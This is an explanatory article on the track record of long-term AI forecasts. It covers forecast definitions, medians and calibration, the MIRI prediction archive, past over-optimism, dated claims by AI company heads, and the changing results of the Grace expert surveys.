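# How accurate long-term AI forecasts have been, and which comparisons to forecast from

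## What a long-term AI forecast is and how it can be checked

A long-term AI forecast is a prediction, made years or decades ahead, of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a certain level of ability or change the world by a certain amount. Computer scientists have published such forecasts since the 1950s. Today they also come from surveys of researchers, online forecasting platforms, groups that build quantitative models of AI progress, and the heads of AI companies. Enough of the older dates have passed, and enough shorter predictions have come due, to check how accurate the forecasters have been. This requires knowing exactly what each of them predicted, which can be hard to establish.

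### What people forecast

The narrowest forecasting target is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. In 2026, users of Metaculus, an online platform that pools predictions, were forecasting the highest score that any system would reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Their median forecast was 96.5%, and anyone will be able to look up the answer. The score's meaning outside the test is less clear. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that scores on leading benchmarks often approach the maximum within two years of release, and that a high score may reflect training aimed at the test. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be badly wrong about when machines will be able to do a given job.

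Surveys of researchers usually ask about all jobs at once, using the standard term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. An earlier survey by other researchers used an easier definition, a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. The 2016 round of the Grace survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), extended the definition to all tasks and added the condition on cost. HLMI forecasts made before 2016 may therefore refer to a different event from later ones.

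Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of forecasters, uses a more exact definition. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and "general AI". Its criteria for general AI, which Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, include a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and the robotic assembly of a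 model car. Neither the Institute's definition nor these criteria are harder to meet in every respect, because only Metaculus requires physical work and only the Institute requires high performance in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The dates differ accordingly. In 2026 the Metaculus medians were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, while the Institute's experts gave 2050, assuming AGI comes before 2100. A journalist could report all three as "the forecast for AGI". Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 is surely because different people made the forecasts, but the two Metaculus dates come from much the same crowd and are still about three years apart.

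Other forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some forecasters measure this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First a capability exists somewhere, usually inside the company that built it, then people use it widely, and then society changes measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

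Questions that look equivalent can produce very different forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks, and others about the "full automation of labor", which covers all occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. But the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents to the HLMI question were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

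### Medians, modes and dates that pass

A single year is a poor summary of what most careful forecasters believe. They hold a probability distribution: some chance for next year, some for the year after, and often some chance that the thing never happens. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gives these (invented) chances for an AI milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by its end |
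|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 14% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 34% |
| 2029 | 9% | 43% |
| 2030 | 7% | 50% |
| 2031 | 6% | 56% |
| 2032 | 5% | 61% |
| 2033 or later | 29% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

The forecast's mode, the single most likely year, is 2027, though that year has only a 14% chance. Its median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2030. It has no mean, because dates that include "never" can't be averaged. Koby Lewis (2026), in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, notes that "a two-year timeline" can therefore mean a median, some other percentile, or an average over only the cases where AGI arrives.

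Some news stories have misreported changes in AI forecasts by confusing the mode with the median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI taking over AI research. One of its writers, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that 2027 was close to the team's modal year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the median dates for AGI at publication were 2028 for the lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for Lifland. When the group released new numbers some months later, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the new medians with the old mode of about 2027. Kokotajlo's median did slip, but from 2028 to the end of 2030.

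A forecaster's median can also move later without any change of mind. If the milestone does not arrive in 2026 or 2027, the forecaster in the table can rule out the 22% assigned to those years, which leaves 78%. Half of that is 39%, the sum of the original chances for 2028 through 2032. The new median is therefore the end of 2032, two years later than before, though the forecaster has learned only that the milestone has not arrived yet.

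A survey's median year also depends on how it treats the possibility that the technology never arrives. Grace and colleagues ask each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and average the curves. The average HLMI curve crosses 50% in 2047. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a chance that HLMI never arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute asks separately whether AGI will arrive and when. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those years. Comparing 2050 directly with 2047 therefore understates the difference between the two surveys' forecasts.

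When a forecast's median date passes without the event, this counts somewhat against the forecast but doesn't refute it, since by definition half of its probability lay after the median. For example, the person who opened Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* recorded on its page that the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was then 18 October 2025. At the end of that month the Metaculus question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was still open, and its median had moved to October 2027. Suppose one forecaster had given 50% to arrival by 18 October 2025 and another had given 10%. Their probabilities for non-arrival were 0.5 and 0.9, a ratio of 1.8, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favor the more cautious one by about 64 to 36. If the bolder forecaster had said 95%, the ratio would be 18, and the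 observer should mostly disregard that forecaster.

How a forecast resolves can depend as much on its criteria as on the technology. One bettor on the Manifold page backed "no" because the criteria for weakly general AI involve the old video game Montezuma's Revenge and require a single unified system. Another user objected to letting "industry experts" settle the bet, arguing that they are biased.

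### Calibration and the Brier score

Many forecasts from the same person allow better checks than a single predicted date does. One is calibration, which is how closely the person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives three events 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first two happen. The gaps are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the score is

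(0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.07.

Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so 0.07 is good, though three questions are weak evidence of skill. Because the gaps are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21; saying 100% to sound confident worsens the expected score to 0.30.

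Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but did not indicate which were more likely. Another forecaster gives 80% to five of the events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better Brier score, 0.16 instead of 0.25, for partly distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't.

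One can score a distribution over dates the same way, by splitting it into yes-or-no questions. If the milestone in the table has not arrived by the end of 2028, the forecaster's 8%, 22% and 34% earn scores of about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.12. But all three scores reflect the same fact, that the milestone has not arrived. A rival who says 1% every year will score better every year until it does. A long run of good scores on a rare, important event may therefore show only that the forecaster keeps predicting it won't happen yet.

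### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters can also use the track record of similar cases. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below average, yet his own estimate minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

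The team's own estimates were an inside view: they reasoned from the workings of the case itself, such as the chapters already finished and those still to write. Fox's answer was an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. Those cases are the reference class, and how often or how fast something happened within the class is the base rate. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) turns the idea into a method with three steps:

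1. Choose a reference class of past cases, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Collect the outcomes and work out their distribution.
3. Place the new case in that distribution, and adjust only for good evidence that it differs.

For the textbook, the reference class is the other curriculum teams, of which 40% never finished and 60% took between seven and ten years. If the finishing times are evenly spread, the median across all the teams is about nine and a half years. The team's forecast of two years is shorter than any of the other teams took. Flyvbjerg's own example uses 172 completed road projects. Their record implies that planners who want less than a 20% risk of going over budget should add 32% to their estimate, which raises a £100 million estimate to £132 million.

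Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He says a well-chosen reference class gives a rough estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts. Flyvbjerg has more confidence in the outside view and expects it to beat the inside view for most projects, but he concedes that it may miss unprecedented outcomes and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both problems apply to forecasts of transformative AI, and people disagree sharply about which past cases resemble it.

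### Checking forecasts of something that has not happened

The arrival of transformative AI would be a single event, so nobody can compute a calibration curve from it or have a track record of predicting it before it happens. If it arrives in a year to which one forecaster gave a 5% chance and another gave 10%, the result will barely show whether the second forecaster was more skilled or just luckier. The evidence on accuracy therefore has to be indirect.

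Long-term forecasts can be partly checked against intermediate events. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, a new model had already reached 3.1 hours. This result is evidence about the pace of progress on software tasks. It is evidence about progress toward AGI only to the extent that those tasks represent the rest of human work, which is disputed.

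Shorter forecasts by the same people also provide evidence, since someone who is consistently wrong about next year deserves less trust about 2050. Being right about next year is weaker evidence that someone will be right about 2050. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters may be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions but poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. They also note that AI researchers know the technology but aren't trained forecasters, that skilled forecasters lack this technical knowledge, and that no data show which kind of expertise deserves more weight.

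Other fields have many long-range forecasts whose outcomes are known, but some of those forecasts helped bring about what they predicted. Gordon Moore called his law of chip progress "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because firms expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind the curve. AI forecasts may have a similar effect if they attract money and talent, in which case a correct date would be partly a result of the forecast itself.

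## Grading archives of published predictions

The most direct way to check AI forecasts is to collect old ones and compare them with what happened. This only partly works for human-level AI, because many of the predicted dates haven't arrived yet. Researchers who studied the first archives therefore also looked for indirect signs of skill, such as whether experts agree with each other and whether their predicted dates differ from laypeople's. Other fields have many more long-range forecasts whose dates have passed, but surprisingly few are precise enough to grade.

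### The database of 95 predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled the best-known archive for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% year if the predictor gave one. When someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

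The rules for turning predictions into dates can shift the results by years. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, yet a midpoint rule can place them 50 years apart. AI Impacts later cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries and some repeat predictions by the same person. This left 65 entries and the median prediction at 2030. When AI Impacts instead coded the year from which each person said AI was more likely than not, the median became 2037.

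Armstrong and Sotala found the dates widely scattered, with gaps of fifty years between predictions common even among experts. They also tested two folk theories. One is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, because such a date makes their work seem relevant but can't embarrass them during their current career. They found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They call this weak evidence, and that seems right, because some ten-year window has to be the most popular and about two thirds of the predictions fell outside this one. The other theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. This theory failed, as only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan fell within five years of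 its end.

The headline finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. This turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error, which Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, tracked down after noticing that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person argued. The label "expert authority" meant that a prediction rested on expert intuition without further reasons, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups sorted by occupation:

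| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, though the samples are small. This removes one argument against the experts but isn't evidence for them, since a group can have distinctive views and still be wrong. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepts the correction but maintains that AI experts are poor at predicting dates, because they disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and research on expertise suggests that people can't become skilled at this task. Experts do well when problems repeat and they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts the arrival of AI usually gets no feedback.

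The disagreement shows that many individual predictions are wrong by decades, because two dates fifty years apart can't both be close. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that the whole distribution may still be informative when most individual predictions are not.

### Optimism among those who predict

The groups' predictions may differ partly because of who joins each group. People who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to go into AI research, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it directly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gaps between groups in the MIRI data to estimate how large this effect could be. Among predictions made since 2000, the median year was 2030 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else, though the first and last groups had only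 six people each. On these figures, selection bias accounts for at most about two decades of difference between the two kinds of researcher, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

These are upper limits, because the researchers may know something that outsiders don't. They are also measured against other people's opinions, because nobody knows the true date. Events since then have made the supposed optimists look less extreme. In 2026, Metaculus users gave November 2030 as the date for general AI, which is earlier than the AGI researchers' median of 2033, although the two groups were not forecasting exactly the same thing.

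A second bias comes from which opinions reach print. People who expect AI in ten years usually have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect nothing for a century. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes how archivists can make this worse. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. The original archive recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and ignored Kapor's. It also included several predictions of "70 years" from a group who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The archive kept only the first answer, so the figure of 70 years reflects the options offered more than the respondents' own estimates.

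This should affect surveys less, because most respondents agree to take part before they see the questions. Survey medians are somewhat later than the medians of public statements by similar people. AI Impacts very roughly estimates the difference at less than a decade.

### Failed predictions and the early years

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole archive with the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The failed predictions were for dates about as many years ahead as the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably contain the same errors.

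AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, every prediction from 1980 has failed, along with the 10-year and 20-year predictions from 1990 and the 10-year predictions from 2000. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although these were a third of all predictions. A collection of failures leaves out predictions whose dates haven't passed, so it makes past predictions look shorter-term than they were. If the failures still resemble the whole archive, later predictors must have chosen different horizons from earlier ones.

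Comparing old and new predictions directly is better. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. This is weak evidence against the predictors, since people who learned from events should have changed their horizons as the evidence changed. But a constant horizon can be reasonable. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived yet, will always have a median arrival date twenty years away.

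The exception is the archive's six predictions from before 1980. All six gave a shorter time than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. These early predictions are the main source of the idea that AI researchers always promise too much. Luke Muehlhauser examined that idea for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions to their original sources. His report, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), finds one real wave of over-optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. The MIRI archive contains only three predictions from between 1971 and 1992 that give a date for human-level AI, and two of them are by the same person. Senior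 researchers had learned from the earlier failure, and they introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where they warned colleagues against excessive expectations.

On this account, anyone who discounts today's forecasts because of past hype is relying on one episode, which was real but involved a small group of people. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face services and in jobs that involve handling rough surroundings. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting the equivalent of HLMI. That may be too generous,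 since people could keep a comparative advantage even if machines could do everything, but the machines of 1980 fell far short of the prediction on either reading.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". It had not been substantially solved by the mid-1990s. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". That quotation is probably not genuine, because Minsky denied saying it and the article has many plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

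The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in stating his uncertainty, but both ranges he gave were too early. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989, if it came within a century at all. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

The sceptics are harder to grade because they rarely gave dates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that the AI methods of the time could not produce human-like intelligence. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find the report weak, judges it largely correct about those methods and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the 1960s. Some of these claims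 are false if read literally. Muehlhauser judges them by the narrower meaning, and admits that he can't know what he would have thought of the report without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a sceptical forecast that is easier to check. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect "spectacular results within the next decade or two" from efforts to simulate the brain's nerve cells on computers. He was right about that period, and he also called the research important in the long run.

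Cautious statements like Shannon's rarely appear in collections of old predictions. The web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists only famous misses, so it can't show how common such misses were. Even careful studies start from what people remember. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, all famous. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early AI publications did not say how soon human-level AI would come, and that doubters may have had less reason to write about it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years.

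### Long-range forecasts outside AI

Forecasts about other technologies might show whether AI is a special case. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of eight reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely, a poor result for events described as very likely. However, the panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication to be correct.

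Computing also stands out in a later study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others. The researchers could not determine why from their data. One possible reason is that many computing forecasts depended on hardware getting steadily cheaper, which it did. Forecasts of human-level AI from the same decades also depended on new ideas, and they did badly. A good record for computing forecasts in general is therefore weak evidence that AI timelines will be accurate.

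Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon were related to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods such as extrapolating a trend. Forecasts based on expert judgment were the most likely to come true eventually, which suggests that experts are better at predicting what will happen than when. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. The selection effects described above make it doubtful that this also holds for AI. If it did, there would be no reason to add years to every forecast.

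This study came from a larger project for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) traces it to a 2012 report by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. The report also found that method and time horizon mattered most, but it describes the same work, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

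Muehlhauser later commissioned a follow-up from Mullins, limited to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that little can be learned from this study, or any similar one he found, about how accurate such forecasts are. The basic problem is vague wording. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to grade. But a 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and a chess computer may or may not count as a high-IQ machine. Another 1964 forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The grader has to decide what counts as reliable, already knowing how good weather forecasts were in those years. Strict and generous graders can both defend their scores, and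 both will find it hard to ignore the outcome.

Even clearly worded forecasts often came without probabilities, so nobody can tell how well calibrated the forecasters were. A high hit rate is also unimpressive when the forecasts were easy, such as a forecast that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. A fair test needs a comparison with a simple forecasting method, which most archives lack. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses and found that the long-term ones did worse, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of random guessing convincing.

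He lists Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, among the studies with many of these problems. Kott and Perconti graded forecasts from the 1990s of the weapons and equipment armies would have by 2020. The study appeared two years before that date, so any forecast that had not yet come true could still come true in time.

A test from political forecasting avoids several of these faults. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the probabilities of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). One set of questions asked which of about twenty countries and other groups would openly declare that they had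 nuclear weapons. Another, posed only in 1997, asked which countries' borders would change. The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Give every case the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Predict no change anywhere | 0.12 | 0.23 |

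The base-rate rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual frequency of change (12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions), which only became known afterward. The forecasters still beat it. On average, the nuclear specialists gave a 72% chance to cases in which a declaration came within 25 years and 9% to cases in which it didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the others. Expertise can therefore help over 25 years, but it doesn't always, and it isn't obvious in advance which topics it will help with.

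Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage depends on three countries. The researchers also chose slow-moving events to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Forecasters mainly had to recognize which countries on a list were most at risk, and a plausible list existed because several of those countries already had weapons programs. Someone forecasting the year AGI will arrive has no comparable list of cases to rank.

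### Dated claims by AI companies

Some heads of AI companies now give deadlines of a year or two, so their claims can be checked sooner. The LessWrong forum user jessicata collects AI predictions every year and grades those that have come due. Eleven predictions in the latest collection were about 2025. jessicata graded one as correct, one as partly correct and nine as wrong, mostly wrong or probably wrong. Eight of those nine overestimated AI. The ninth, jessicata's own, underestimated how well language models would handle a simple word puzzle.

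Two of the eleven came from the heads of well-known AI companies. In 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata marked this mostly false, adding that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. In 2025 Musk said that AI "smarter than any human at anything" might arrive that year and, if not, would come in 2026 "for sure".

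The other was by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". The six months ended that September. The grade was "false in the relevant sense", but readers disagreed about the relevant sense because Amodei had not said whose code he meant. Counting every line written anywhere would make the claim too easy to satisfy, since a trivial script can produce endless lines. jessicata preferred to count code that large technology companies actually put into use, and thought that AI's share of it was below 90% at the time. One reader cited a separate evaluation which found that the claim had failed even at Anthropic, measured in lines. Another replied that AI might write a larger share of routine business software than of Anthropic's code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei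 was right about the direction and probably wrong about the date, although his wording leaves room to dispute the date.

Mark Zuckerberg's claim about code, also from 2025, was narrower. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own projects to build coding agents, not counting autocomplete. A reporter who summarized both claims as "AI will write the code" would leave out the differences in company, share of code and deadline needed to judge whether each came true.

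Grading predictions as true or false also hides how large the errors were. One forecaster expected a freely available model to match OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025, and a Chinese model did so in the fourth. Another expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, by the end of the year, when the best score was about 37%. A third gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. All three predictions count as false. AI helped prove one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

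The first predictions to reach their deadlines are not a fair sample of opinion about AI, for the same reason that the failures in the MIRI archive were not. Predictions of enormous changes within a year can be checked first, and the people who make them tend to be the most optimistic. jessicata acknowledges this selection effect. Most of the collection concerns 2026 or later. Anthropic forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners' intellectual abilities in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029.

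Companies have also made forecasts that were too cautious. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

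## Surveys of AI researchers compared with events

Archives of published predictions overrepresent people who wanted to make predictions. A survey can largely avoid this by putting the same questions to everyone in a defined group. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions have hardly changed, and the dates for some of its shorter-term forecasts have now passed.

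### The respondents and the questions

Grace's team writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the team expanded the list to six venues. That year it wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those with working addresses. The team offered $50 for taking part, after a pilot in which payment clearly raised the response rate. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to reduce self-selection by people with strong views about AI risk. The other rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 1,580 in 2024. The report on the 2024 round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out only in September 2026.

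Besides HLMI, the 2023 respondents forecast 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model. A milestone counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent was randomly assigned four milestones, so each milestone got around 250 answers, mostly from people who don't specialize in it.

The questions about dates come in two forms. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI). The team turns each person's answers into a probability curve, then averages the curves year by year, giving the two forms equal weight.

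### Dates for human-level AI

The table shows when the averaged curves reach 10% and 50% for HLMI (all tasks) and for full automation of labor (all occupations).

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | All occupations, 10% | All occupations, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved in the first six years of the surveys. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave it as 2059, which later data cleaning changed to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 survey drew respondents from more venues, but this doesn't seem to explain the shift, because respondents from the original two conferences had very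 similar opinions to the full sample. Oddly, forecasts for the 32 milestones common to both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. These milestones were closer, so their dates had less room to move. Still, researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for HLMI much more than their forecasts for the steps toward it.

Only one of the dates in the table has passed. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive. That is consistent with their forecast, but also with almost any more sceptical one.

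A bigger problem is that the dates depend heavily on how the team words the question. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from 2023. When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. When others were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only when the question asked about 40 years. The team assigned the two forms at random, so both groups should have had the same beliefs. After curve fitting, the first form gives a median of about 2040 and the second about 2057. Nobody knows which form produces more accurate forecasts.

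The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger and harder to justify. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the chance of full automation by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. But the occupation curve reaches only 20% in 2051, four years after the HLMI curve passes 50%.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This difference could explain the gap only if respondents thought such disruption very likely. If HLMI has at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2051 in an undisrupted world, and full automation has only a 20% chance overall by then, the chance of an undisrupted world can be at most 40%. Few AI researchers can have meant to forecast at least a 60% chance of a serious disruption to science by mid-century.

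Misreading is a more likely cause. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought full automation required employers to adopt the machines, although the question rules this out. Even Sarma and colleagues, who review AGI forecasts professionally, describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment. Alternatively, thinking about surgeons and truck drivers first may have made respondents notice obstacles that the word "tasks" had not brought to mind, in which case the later date might be the more considered one.

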